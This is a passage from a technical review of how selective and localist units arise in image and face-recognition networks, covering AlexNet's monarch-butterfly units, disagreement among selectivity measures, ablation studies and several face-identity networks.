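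Their explanation is that a network benefits from a few localist units but does not need to form them if the output layer already provides them. They predicted that localist units would be rare in the layer just before the output of deep classifiers, most of which use one-hot output codes.

Another possibility is that a dedicated hidden unit is more useful under a distributed code, where it can help set all 50 output units. Under a one-hot code, it mainly serves to switch on a single output unit, which can receive the class block's signal just as well through many partly selective hidden units. Gale and colleagues did not test either explanation.

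The one-hot networks differed in more than the type of code. They had ten output units instead of 50, and they may have learned more slowly. In *Beyond One-hot Encoding* (2018), AlexNet learned two large image collections faster with random output codes than with one-hot codes. If these small networks did too, the one-hot versions had less time after learning the task for their gaps to grow past 0.05. This could explain part of the fall, but Gale and colleagues report only the counts after 45,000 epochs.

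### Whether the output code can favour a class

One-hot codes produced few localist units, but they make it easier to explain which classes get one. Suppose a face classifier uses one-hot codes and has the same number of photographs of each person. Now swap the output units of two people, Anna and Ben. The starting weights into every output unit come from the same random distribution, so a start with these two units' weights also swapped is exactly as likely as the original. From that start, every training step is the same as before except that the two output units have swapped roles, so the hidden units develop identically. Over many seeds, Anna is therefore equally likely to get a localist unit whichever output unit she has.

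*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) states the general principle that if a relabelling does not change the distribution of starting weights, and training treats relabelled networks the same way, then the relabelling does not change the distribution of trained weights either. The most common training methods meet the second condition as long as the loss, the settings and the stopping rule treat all the interchangeable parts alike.

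If the codes are one-hot, the classes are balanced, and one person consistently gets a localist unit across seeds, the reason must lie in the photographs. A single training run is not enough to show this, because anyone may get a localist unit by chance from the starting weights. The person's face need not be unusual, since their photographs might share a background or show them looking much the same each time.

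The principle also applies to hidden units, which are interchangeable before training, so a unit's number carries no information. Unit 312 responded to the ninth person in one of Vankov and Bowers's networks, but in another run any of the 500 units could respond to that person. Comparisons across seeds must therefore be based on which people have localist units, regardless of the units' numbers.

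Random distributed codes lack the symmetry between classes. Two 50-bit codes with 25 ones each differ in 50 − 2k places if they share k ones. The average of k is 12.5 and its standard deviation is about 1.8, so the codes differ in 25 places on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. Some pairs are therefore much closer than others, and some classes get more isolated codes. If Anna has an isolated code and Ben does not, exchanging their codes changes the task for both.

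An isolated code might make a localist unit more likely. Classes with similar codes can share hidden units that drive their common output bits, so a class with an isolated code has fewer hidden units it can share. Neither Vankov and Bowers nor Gale and colleagues report how isolated the favoured classes' codes were, so this remains a conjecture.

There is good evidence that the assignment of codes to classes affects accuracy, at least in simpler classifiers. In *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023) tried all 3.6 million ways of assigning ten codes to ten classes. On images of handwritten digits, with a random 8-bit code, test accuracy ranged from about 77% to about 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was about 32.5% when similar classes had similar codes, 29% on average, and 25.5% when similar classes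 had dissimilar codes. Accuracy varied much less when all codes were equally far apart, as one-hot codes are.

These results support the premise of the arbitrary-mapping explanation, that it is harder to give similar-looking classes very different codes. They are not direct evidence about localist units, because the image classifiers had no hidden layer. The effect is likely to be smaller with 50-bit codes, since Evron and colleagues found less variation with longer codes. It is still large enough that researchers using random distributed codes should not conclude that a class is favoured because of its images unless they also vary which class gets which code.

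### Equally distinctive classes

Gale and colleagues designed their classes to be equally distinctive. Every class had a block of 50 ones and the same density of random bits elsewhere, and when they damaged the blocks, they used the same rate for all of them. The position of a block made no difference either. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) shows that the order of the input units does not affect standard training of a fully connected network, provided the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution.

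The experiments suggest that both the shared feature and the output code help explain why localist units arise. They do not show whether a class with a clearer feature than the other classes in its network would get more units, because the sparseness and damage results compare different networks, and all ten classes in each network were changed together. If the classes within one network differed, a class with a weaker feature might still get a localist unit, or the network might form these units only for the classes where they are easiest to build.

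The dropout table shows that networks trained without dropout averaged nearly two localist units per class, but one had only eight in total. At least two of its ten classes must therefore have had none, although their blocks were as large and as reliable as those of the other classes. The cause must have been the starting weights, the random bits or the output codes. Gale and colleagues do not report which classes had localist units in each network, so we cannot tell from their results how often equally distinctive classes had none, or whether classes with isolated codes had more.

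## The monarch butterfly units of AlexNet

In 2018, Gale and colleagues predicted that localist units would be rare just before the output layer of deep classifiers with one-hot codes. In 2020, they examined such a layer in AlexNet as part of a comparison of selectivity measures. They used a copy of the network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and kept the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. They then recorded the responses of 233 filters in the last convolutional layer, conv5, and of units in the next two layers, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7.

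None of these 5,210 units was localist. The sample left out about 40% of the units in fc6 and fc7, but even its best units were far from localist. Excluding the pictures of each class that the network failed to recognise probably made the units look more selective than they are.

The unit with the highest precision in fc6, the unit with the best recall at perfect precision and the unit with the highest informedness were all selective for the monarch, an orange butterfly with black veins.

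### What the units respond to

Of the 60 images that most strongly activate unit fc6.1199, 59 show monarchs. The unit's precision is therefore 0.98, far above the 0.75 required of an "object detector", and its mean selectivity is 0.92. But the network correctly classified 1,241 monarch photographs, and these 59 are only 5% of that total. The others are spread over the whole range of activations, from 0 to 95, and 72 do not activate the unit at all. In an earlier version of the study, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) reported that zero was by far the most common activation for monarchs, and that people can easily identify the butterflies in the photographs that produced it.

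The unit's mean selectivity is high mostly because about 597,000 images do not activate it, which lowers the average for non-monarch images. Monarchs activate it at 39.2 on average, so a score of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for all other images. But these images outnumber monarchs by 580 to 1, and together they account for about 96% of the unit's total activation.

Unit fc7.255 had the highest recall at perfect precision in the sample, at 0.08. About 99 monarchs activated it more strongly than every image of something else, but the other 92% did not. The paper also gives this unit a precision of 0.97, which is hard to reconcile with the recall. If the top 99 images are all monarchs, precision among the top 60 has to be 1. A precision of 0.97 would fit the top 100, which the 2019 version used, if the recall was rounded up slightly.

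### How far the measures disagree

The monarch units are extreme cases, but the measures also disagree about ordinary units. The 2019 version gives these averages:

| Measure | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at perfect precision | below 0.0025 | below 0.0025 | below 0.0025 |
| Precision among the top 100 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Mean selectivity, highest class | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
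| Mean selectivity, second-highest class | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The last two rows show a problem with mean selectivity. A unit that is highly selective for one class should not be almost as selective for another, but most units score nearly the same for both. Unit fc7.0 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class in its top 100 images is the orangutan. In the 2020 study, 1,487 of the 2,239 units sampled in fc7 had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

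Recall at perfect precision has the opposite problem, because a unit closely tied to a class can still score low. Gale and colleagues also measured the output unit for goldfinches, which was explicitly trained to respond to that class. It scored only 0.084, about the same as the best monarch unit, although almost all goldfinches activated it fairly strongly. After softmax, which turns output activations into probabilities, the score was 0.95.

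Both versions of the study also include a test with human judges. For each of 3,299 units, the researchers generated 100 images that strongly activated it and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object for 59% of the output units, but for only 4% of the conv5 filters and 3% of the fc6 units. Even for units on which the volunteers agreed, different measures sometimes indicated different classes. Volunteers saw dogs in the images for one conv5 filter, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

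The researchers found the same kind of disagreement in newer networks. Network Dissection, an automated method, checks whether a filter is active in the parts of an image that show a given object. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, none of the 60 images that most activated the best "bus" filter came from the most closely matching bus class. The filter's mean selectivity was 0.52.

### Counting the false alarms

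The highest informedness in the sample was 0.91, for unit 3290, which also preferred monarchs. This is a strong result in the sense that some cut-off puts at least 91% of monarchs above it and at least 91% of all other images below it. But there are 720,295 other images, so even a small share of them is a large number.

Informedness equals recall minus the share of other images above the cut-off. Recall cannot exceed 1, so that share is at most 0.09:

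0.09 × 720,295 ≈ 64,800 other images

These would join at most 1,241 monarchs, which makes the largest possible share of false alarms among the images above the cut-off:

64,800 / (64,800 + 1,241) ≈ 98.1%

Gale and colleagues put this share of false alarms at over 99%, which does not fit the other numbers. At 99%, a unit has 99 false alarms for every monarch, so its informedness can be at most 0.83. Unit fc6.1199, for which the paper also gives "over 99%", is just within that limit at 0.82. But 72 monarchs do not activate it, so its recall is at most 0.94 and its share of false alarms at most about 98.7%.

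The paper's terms add to the confusion. Its methods section defines the false-alarm rate as the share of non-monarch images above the cut-off, which cannot exceed 9% for unit 3290. The 99% must therefore be the share of images above the cut-off that are not monarchs, which is how the results section explains it.

Despite the discrepancy, unit 3290 does not qualify as a monarch detector. The paper reports that, for every unit, at least 96% of the images above the best cut-off were false alarms, which implies at least 28,000 false alarms for unit 3290. At this unit's best cut-off, images of other things outnumber monarchs by between 24 and 52 to one.

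Such a unit can still be very useful in combination with others. Suppose five units each respond above their cut-offs to every monarch and to 9% of other images, with independent errors. Only about four of the 720,295 other images would then pass all five cut-offs. Real units make overlapping errors, so the number would be higher, but the example shows how a network can recognise monarchs reliably without a localist unit for them.

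### Why the monarch

The monarch's lead comes from a single trained network, so it may be due partly to the starting weights. The monarch's three top units are also not independent evidence, because fc7 gets its input from fc6, and a unit that favours monarchs in fc6 can produce others in fc7. If separately trained copies of AlexNet kept favouring the monarch, the cause would have to be its photographs, either their number or what they show, because AlexNet's one-hot outputs treat all classes alike.

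There is some indirect evidence that AlexNet recognises monarchs easily. ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs per class, and the network classified an average of 722 per class correctly. For the monarch it classified 1,241 correctly, or roughly 95% if the class is of average size. A distinctive look could explain this, but so could photographs that closely resemble one another, for example because most show a single butterfly on a flower. Accuracy also depends on the trained hidden units, so it is not an independent measure of distinctiveness.

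Gale and colleagues conclude only that unit fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in monarchs than in other categories. The feature seems to be missing from some monarchs and present in many other images, so it is weaker than a short-cut and closer to the damaged blocks in their artificial classes. They did not measure how distinctive any class looks.

The case therefore fits the idea that a visually striking class attracts selective units, but it is only one class, singled out because of the result. A fair test would be to score all 1,000 classes for distinctiveness from their images and check whether the scores predict which classes the most selective units respond to most strongly.

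### Object detectors and their importance

The term "object detector" comes from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet and one on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 0.75, as judged by paid raters. The scene network had more object detectors than the ImageNet network, although nobody had labelled the objects in its training photographs.

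This claim is broader than the one Gale and colleagues tested. Raters could name a colour, a texture or an object, whereas Gale and colleagues counted how many of the top images belonged to one output class. A unit that responds to dogs in general might satisfy the raters but would score poorly on that count, because ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds. The low average precision in AlexNet is therefore not strong evidence against Zhou and colleagues. The monarch unit is a better counterexample, because it passes the threshold even on this narrower count and still misses most monarchs.

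Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest, as one reasonable standard, that at some cut-off the unit should respond to most images of the class, and most of the images it responds to should belong to the class. None of the units they examined came close to meeting this standard.

Researchers also dispute whether networks rely on their selective units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched units off one at a time and measured how much the network's performance fell. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between a unit's mean selectivity and its importance was −0.43, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, which is close to zero. The 2019 version of Gale's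 study suggests that the flaws of mean selectivity may explain these results. Those flaws can be only part of the explanation, because Morcos and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated their analyses with mutual information, a measure of how much a unit's activation reveals about the class.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued that overall accuracy is a poor measure of the damage done by removing a unit. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing units with higher class selectivity tended to produce a larger drop for the worst-affected class. When the five most important units for a class were removed, the class lost 28% of its accuracy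 on average, while removing random units had almost no effect.

The bed unit also shows why the preferred class can be a poor guide to what a unit represents. It is important for at least two classes because both contain beds. This makes it more like a face classifier's unit for glasses than its unit for one person.

Removing units from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

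loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The average covers the convolutional layers but not the output layer, which has to be selective. They trained 20 networks at each setting, each with a different seed.

When Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity in ResNet18, a deeper network than AlexNet, its test accuracy rose by over 2% on a set of small ImageNet pictures. On CIFAR-10, a similar network lost no accuracy when average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20, to nearly zero. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tested. In the penalised networks, selectivity also decreased in combinations of units, so it had not merely moved there from single units.

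These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because a network may come to depend on a bed unit that it could have done without if training had gone differently. But the results make it harder to explain selective units by their usefulness to the finished classifier. They also don't explain why only some classes get selective units, because the penalty applied to all classes equally.

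Selective units may be more useful during training than after it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues from results on selectivity that class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks work. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs. If so, the classes that a network learns first might be more likely to get selective units. This could favour an easily recognised class such as the monarch, though nobody has shown that it does.

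### Newer image models

Most of the work on AlexNet's units is from before 2021, but more recent studies have found that measures of selectivity still disagree. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four measures of face selectivity to VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained to recognise both faces and objects. One measure classified up to 20% of the units as selective for faces, while the other three classified no more than 3%. The measure that best predicted how much the network depended on a filter had a rank correlation of only 0.29 in absolute value with the effect of removing it. But when Lado and Dobs selected 96 filters by each measure and used them to identify 100 people, accuracy was about the same for all four. They measured selectivity for faces over other objects, not for one person over others.

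Judging units by their top images also remains common, although a language model can now replace the human raters. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether a unit responded to a single visual feature, based on the images that most activated the unit and maps of where it was active. This method can check many more units, but because the judge sees only the top images, it misses the same thing precision does, which is images that contain the feature but don't activate the unit, such as the monarchs that fail to activate fc6.1199.

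Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and exchange information between them. What counts as a unit is less clear in these models. *IRIS* (2026) compares three options for measuring responses to the orientation of lines: the raw numbers passed between layers, the hidden units inside each layer, and features that a separate training step extracts from many units together. A class might have a selective unit under one definition and none under another.

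Some hidden units in vision transformers favour particular classes. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces the units that contribute most to the output for each image. At most layers, some of these units appear far more often for images of one class, and classes with similar meanings tend to rely on similar units. This suggests that classes similar in meaning share many units, but it does not establish whether a class with no similar classes is more likely to have a unit of its own.

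## Two face-recognition networks examined unit by unit

Vankov and Bowers trained their network to identify 40 people and studied its responses to photographs of those same people. Practical face-recognition systems also have to handle people they were not trained on. Engineers train a network to classify thousands of people, discard its output layer, and use the activations of the top hidden layer as a description of any face. If two photographs produce similar activations, they probably show the same person. Two research groups have studied the individual units of such a layer, each using a network with 512 units in that layer. One group concluded that single units are highly selective for particular people, while the other argued against interpreting single units this way.

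### DeepID2+

Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, introduced a convolutional network named DeepID2+. They trained it on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people, with two objectives. One was to classify each photograph by person, as in the classifiers described so far. The other applied directly to the hidden layer. For two photographs with hidden activations f and g, the error is:

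same person: ½‖f − g‖²

different people: ½ max(0, m − ‖f − g‖)²

Here ‖f − g‖ is the distance between the two sets of activations, and m is a fixed margin. The error is zero when photographs of the same person produce identical activations and photographs of different people produce activations at least m apart.

This objective may help explain why selective units arise, because it rewards units that respond the same way to every photograph of a person, regardless of the person's output code. Its contribution is unclear because every version of DeepID2+ that Sun and colleagues compare includes it.

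The units are active far too often for each to respond to only one person. Sun and colleagues tested the network on 46,594 photographs of 2,000 people excluded from its training. On average, 292 of the 512 units were active, meaning their activation was above zero, for a given photograph. The average unit was active for 26,565 photographs, or 57% of them, with a standard deviation of 5,754. Each person had about 23 photographs, so a unit that responded to only one person would have been active for about 23. Even a unit four standard deviations below the average would have been active for about 3,500.

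Much of the information about identity lies in which units are active. DeepID2+ was 98.70% accurate at telling whether two photographs showed the same person. When Sun and colleagues replaced every activation with a 1 or a 0, accuracy fell only to 97.67%.

To look for selective units, they used Labeled Faces in the Wild, which includes photographs of politicians such as George Bush and Colin Powell. They ran each photograph through the network twice, once as a mirror image, which gave 1,024 activations per photograph. For each of the five people with the most photographs, they ranked the units by their mean activation for that person. Roughly the first 200 units in each ranking were highly active for the person and much less active on average for everyone else. Units ranked beyond 600 were seldom active for the person but more often active for others. In the middle of the ranking, activations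 for the person largely overlapped with those for other people.

Sun and colleagues report similar results for other people in the collection. Everyone in this network had many units that responded unusually strongly or weakly to them, whereas most people in the 40-person network had no localist unit. Since everyone has selective units in this weaker sense, the question becomes how well each person's best unit separates them from everyone else.

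For some people, the best unit distinguished their photographs from everyone else's with about 97% accuracy. This accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so the person's own photographs count as much as all the others combined. It corresponds to an informedness of 0.94, slightly above the 0.91 of AlexNet's best monarch unit. Like the monarch unit, such a unit can still produce mostly false alarms. For a person with 100 photographs in a collection of 13,000, about 80% of the photographs above the cut-off would show someone else.

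### People without an output code

The training data for DeepID2+ included none of the people in this collection, so George Bush had no output code and no training photographs. Neither an assigned code nor the number of training photographs can therefore explain why some units respond strongly to pictures of him.

The result excludes an explanation based on Bush's own code, but the codes of the 12,000 training identities still shaped the units. If one of those people looked like Bush, a unit might have formed because of that person's code, and it would probably respond to Bush too. The result also doesn't show that Bush looks distinctive. A unit responds to him because its weights match something in his photographs, but that is true of every face to which a unit responds strongly.

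It does show that a unit can separate one person from most others even if the network was never trained to recognise that person. An explanation of why such units arise therefore cannot depend on each person having their own code.

Another experiment bears on whether the units rely on shortcuts. Sun and colleagues covered part of each test face. The network had not trained on covered faces, but with 40% of the face covered it could still match pairs of photographs with over 90% accuracy. Performance fell quickly only beyond 50%, when the eyes were hidden. For the individual people they examined, the pattern of mean activations also stayed largely the same until a large part of the face was hidden.

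If a unit depended on one small mark, its response should change abruptly once something covers the mark. These results suggest that few of the units work that way, although averages over many photographs could hide some that do. Units could still depend on larger features such as hair. A combination of 25 DeepID2+ networks, each trained on a different region of the face, reached 88.2% accuracy with only the forehead and hair visible.

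### Identification from a few random units

*Single unit status in deep convolutional neural network codes for face identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) studied a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. The study used units chosen at random, whereas Sun and colleagues had chosen the best unit for each person. The journal version, *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021), also replicated the results in a network with a different architecture.

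They took 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people from another collection and recorded all 512 activations for each photograph. They then kept a random subset of the units, without retraining the network, and used only those activations to compute the similarity of about 31 million pairs of photographs. They repeated this with 50 random subsets of each size, from 256 units down to two.

They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that two random photographs of the same person are more similar than two random photographs of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC also gives a rough idea of how well the units would identify someone in a line-up. Suppose a line-up has one photograph of each of the 3,531 people, and the network ranks them by their similarity to a new photograph of one of them. The last column estimates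 how many wrong people would rank above the right one.

| Units kept | AUC | Wrong people ranked above the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 | few |
| 16 | 0.95 | about 180 |
| 4 | 0.80 | about 710 |
| 2 | 0.72 | about 990 |

Sixteen random units, or 3% of the layer, are therefore enough to rule out most people but not to name the right one.

These results are hard to explain if each unit is dedicated to one person. Sixteen such units would help with at most 16 of the 3,531 people, and the AUC for everyone else would be close to 0.5. Most units must carry information about most people.

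The units did so while providing largely different clues to identity, which Parde and colleagues compare to recognising a dog from either its tail or its snout. When they measured the correlation between every pair of units, 95% were below 0.17 in absolute value. If the units all carried the same information, it would not matter which ones remained, but the correlations would be much higher.

### The case against tuned units

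Parde and colleagues also measured how much of each unit's variance across photographs is due to differences in identity, gender and viewpoint (the angle of the head).

| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of a unit's variance | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Highest share for any unit | 76.1% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Units with a statistically significant effect | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |
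| Performance with all 512 units | AUC of about 1.0 | 91.1% correct | average error of 7.35 degrees |

The identity figures are somewhat inflated because, with 3,531 people and about six photographs each, differences between people would appear to explain about 16% of the variance by chance alone. The standard correction lowers the average from 69% to about 63%, which is still a large effect.

Gender and viewpoint barely affect single units, yet the whole layer represents both quite accurately. To find out how, Parde and colleagues used principal component analysis, which ranks directions in the layer's 512-dimensional activation space by how much the photographs vary along them. Information about identity was mostly in the first 150 or so directions, gender mostly between the 150th and 200th, and viewpoint mostly beyond the 200th.

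They then compared each unit with these directions. Every unit was about equally aligned with the identity, gender and viewpoint directions, so all three contribute to its response. A unit that represented only gender would have aligned only with the gender directions. The contributions differ greatly in size because photographs differ much less along the later directions. This is why viewpoint accounts for so little of a typical unit's variance.

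Parde and colleagues conclude that the units separate identities but are not tuned to them. A neuroscientist recording from one unit would see high activations for some people and low ones for others, and might describe the unit as tuned to the people with high activations. But a low or average activation also helps identify a person when combined with the activations of other units. The neuroscientist would probably also miss the gender and viewpoint information, because it affects any one unit so little.

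They also give a theoretical reason not to expect units with a clear meaning. If the next step in a network only takes weighted sums of the activations, rotating the layer's axes does not change the output, provided that the output weights rotate too. The distances and angles between faces also stay the same. Training for accuracy therefore does not push the units to line up with meaningful directions, such as gender, or with particular people.

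This reasoning applies less well to DeepID2+. Its units output zero for nearly half of all photographs, and a rotation would turn many of those zeros into positive or negative numbers. The layer's original axes therefore differ from rotated ones, so its units could line up with meaningful directions more often.

### Choosing the best unit for each person

The variance shares don't show whether a layer contains dedicated units. A unit that responded equally to all photographs of one person and not at all to anyone else would have an identity share of 100%, but so would a unit with a different fixed activation for each of the 3,531 people. The random-subset results show that most units are more like the second kind, but they don't rule out a few exceptions.

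The best units in DeepID2+ might seem to be such exceptions. However, some units would reach about 97% even in a layer with no dedicated units, as a rough calculation based on the figures from Parde and colleagues shows. Suppose each person's average activation on each unit is an independent random draw from a normal distribution. Let one unit of measurement be the standard deviation of a hidden unit's activations across all photographs. If identity accounts for 63% of the variance, then:

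- people's averages have a standard deviation of √0.63, or about 0.79
- photographs of one person vary around that person's average with a standard deviation of √0.37, or about 0.61

A given person's average is unremarkable on most units, but the highest of 512 random draws is typically about three standard deviations above the mean, so on the best unit the person's average is about 3.04 × 0.79 = 2.4. About 95% of the person's photographs lie above a cut-off of 1.4 and 92% of everyone else's lie below it, for an accuracy of about 94%. If units with unusually low activations for the person also count, roughly one person in 12 has a unit that reaches 97%.

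The calculation is only approximate for DeepID2+, a different network whose activations are not normally distributed. But it shows that 97% accuracy for some people is weak evidence for dedicated units when researchers choose the best of hundreds of units for each person.

Testing the chosen unit on new photographs would not remove this effect, because the person's average on that unit really is extreme. But other people have extreme averages on it too. In the calculation, about four of 3,531 people would average 2.4 or more on any given unit. Someone who looked at the unit for only one of them might wrongly conclude that it is specific to that person.

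Choosing the best unit works only if the units already carry information about identity. Sun and colleagues ran the same tests on local binary patterns, an older, hand-designed description of image texture. Most of these features did little better than guessing, and none showed comparable selectivity. The selectivity in DeepID2+ therefore depends on something the network learned, even if no unit learned to recognize a particular person.

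### Units that follow attributes

Sun and colleagues also found units that separated faces by attribute, although they had not trained the network on attributes. The best single unit again reached about 97% for at least one attribute. They report clear selectivity for male, white, Black, Asian, child, senior, bald and grey-haired faces. Selectivity was weaker for Indian, young and middle-aged faces, and for black, blond and brown hair.

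They suggest that some of the weaker attributes are visually ambiguous and others are of little use for identifying a person. The same person may appear in photographs with different hair colours, or both as a young adult and in middle age. If this is right, training favours attributes that stay the same across a person's photographs. This explanation fits the objective that penalises different activations for the same person, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it.

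A unit that responds to an attribute can look selective for a person. One example from the paper is a unit that might be active for George Bush and inactive for Colin Powell. Bush is white and Powell was Black, so a unit that responds to skin tone would respond differently to them without representing either man.

It is possible to work out how far an attribute could account for a high accuracy. Suppose a unit is on for every photograph that shows the attribute and off for the rest, the person always has the attribute, and a proportion q of other people's photographs also show it. Then:

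accuracy = (1 + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1 − q/2

About 43% of the photographs that Parde and colleagues used show women. A unit that responded to all women and no men would separate any one woman from everyone else with about 78% accuracy. A unit that responds to a single attribute can reach 97% only if no more than 6% of the other photographs show that attribute. Gender alone therefore cannot reach 97%, but baldness might be rare enough in some collections.

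Visual distinctiveness could matter if units respond to attributes, because people with a rare and consistent attribute should then have the best single units. Sun and colleagues report the best units for people and for attributes separately, so their study does not test this prediction.

The two networks also seem to differ in how closely their units follow attributes. In the network that Parde and colleagues studied, gender explained at most 4.1% of the variance in any of the 512 units. If the activations are roughly normal, the best unit could classify gender with only about 58% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for the whole layer. Choosing the best unit cannot explain the difference between the networks, because 4.1% is already the maximum. The zeros in DeepID2+ may be part of the reason, but the networks also differ in depth, training objective and amount of training data.

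A later study, *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022), also identified a subset of units in a trained face-recognition network that respond selectively to particular people. It found that these units could distinguish new faces too. Units that each responded to only one person would be of little use for this, so the result fits better with units that respond to features many people share to different degrees.

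## Units that respond to groups of similar faces

Wang and colleagues looked for units that respond selectively to one person or a small group of people. They used a version of VGG-16 already trained to recognise faces. The network has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers (FC6, FC7 and the output layer, FC8). They showed it 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and recorded how every unit responded. The network's original training had included 23 of the celebrities, while the other 27 had no output code.

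### Single- and multiple-identity units

A unit had to pass two tests. The first was a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the differences between people's average activations with the differences among photographs of the same person. Wang and colleagues call a unit "identity-selective" if the result is significant at P < 0.01. With 50 people and ten photographs each, a unit passes if differences between people account for at least about 15% of the variance in its activation, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Every layer contained such units, including the earliest, where simple features such as contrast or colourful make-up may be enough for a unit to pass.

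The second test identifies which people the unit responds to. A unit "encodes" a person if its response to that person is more than two standard deviations above its mean response to all 50 people. A single-identity unit encodes one person, and a multiple-identity unit encodes several. Multiple-identity units were more common in later layers, where each encoded more people.

Both tests are far less strict than requiring a localist gap, which allows no overlap between a unit's responses to one person and its responses to everyone else. For example, if differences between people account for 63% of a unit's variance, the corrected average in the network that Parde and colleagues studied, a person can only just pass the second test while many photographs of other people produce similar responses. About half of that person's ten photographs would produce responses above the person's own average,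 but so would about 28 of the 490 photographs of other people.

As with the best units in DeepID2+, many units would pass the test even in a layer with no dedicated units. If people's averages on a unit follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of people, or 1.1 out of 50, lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. About 37% of units would then encode exactly one person, and 32% would encode several. Finding single-identity units is therefore not evidence that any units are dedicated to individual people.

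The second test also favours rare attributes. If a unit responds equally to k of the 50 people and not at all to the rest, those k people are √((50 − k)/k) standard deviations above the mean, a value that rises as k falls. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed the same photographs to hospital patients. Their paper, *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, reports that the set contained 33 men and 17 women. Of the 50 people, 40 were white, nine were Black and one was biracial.

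| The unit responds only to | Standard deviations above the mean | People encoded |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 7.0 | 1 |
| Three people | 4.0 | 3 |
| The nine Black celebrities | 2.1 | 9 |
| The 17 women | 1.4 | 0 |
| The 33 men | 0.7 | 0 |

A unit that perfectly separated women from men would pass the first test but encode nobody. A unit for dark skin would encode nine people, but only because there were so few of them, and it would no longer pass if there were ten. A person with a rare attribute can therefore have more units by this measure even if the network has just as many units for common attributes.

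### What the units contribute to recognition

Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify people from the activations of different groups of units. Identity-selective units carried nearly all the information about identity, and the remaining units could not distinguish people in any test. Units selected for their responses to people of one race or gender could also distinguish people of other races or genders.

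The units did not depend entirely on skin tone or hair colour. Wang and colleagues converted each photograph to only black and white pixels, using a cut-off based on that photograph's brightness, which removes most differences in overall skin tone. Accuracy fell, but the identity-selective units could still distinguish people. Because this result is for many units together, an individual unit might still have depended on skin tone.

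Wang and colleagues also switched units off throughout the network:

| Units removed | Effect on recognition |
|---|---|
| 10% at random | Small loss, mostly in later layers |
| 30–50% at random | Large loss in later layers |
| 70–90% at random | The network can no longer distinguish people |
| All single-identity units | Similar to removing 10% at random |
| All multiple-identity units | Close to the intact network |
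| Both kinds | Similar to removing 30% at random |

Wang and colleagues conclude that single-identity units matter more than multiple-identity units and that each kind can compensate for the loss of the other. The importance of single-identity units depended on how many there were. When they made up more than a tenth of the network, removing them did less damage than removing the same number of units at random. The tests measured accuracy across all 50 people, so they do not show whether removing the units that encode one person makes that person harder to recognise, as removing the bed unit made bedrooms harder to recognise.

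### Some people have more units

The article reports in one sentence that some people were encoded by more single- and multiple-identity units than others, which is its closest result to the question of which classes are favoured. An earlier version of the study, *Face identity selectivity in the deep neural network and human brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2021), charts the share of each layer's units that encode each person. The colour scale is labelled from 1% to 6%, which would be about 41 to 246 of the 4,096 units in FC6.

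The chart labels people only by number, and neither its caption nor the text relates the differences to hair, glasses, skin tone or any other aspect of appearance. The finding therefore doesn't explain why units are unevenly distributed.

Chance alone could explain only small differences between people. If each of the 4,096 units had an independent 2.3% probability of encoding a given person, nearly every person would be encoded by 1.8% to 2.7% of the units. A range of 1% to 6% within one layer would be much too wide to arise by chance. However, the colour scale covers every layer, so some of the range may reflect differences between layers. Units with similar responses would also make the counts vary more than this calculation predicts.

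Prior training is another possible cause. The network had learned to identify 23 of the 50 people, and its units may have adapted to them. Wang and colleagues obtained similar overall results when they excluded those 23, but they do not say whether these people had more units than the rest.

### Region-based coding

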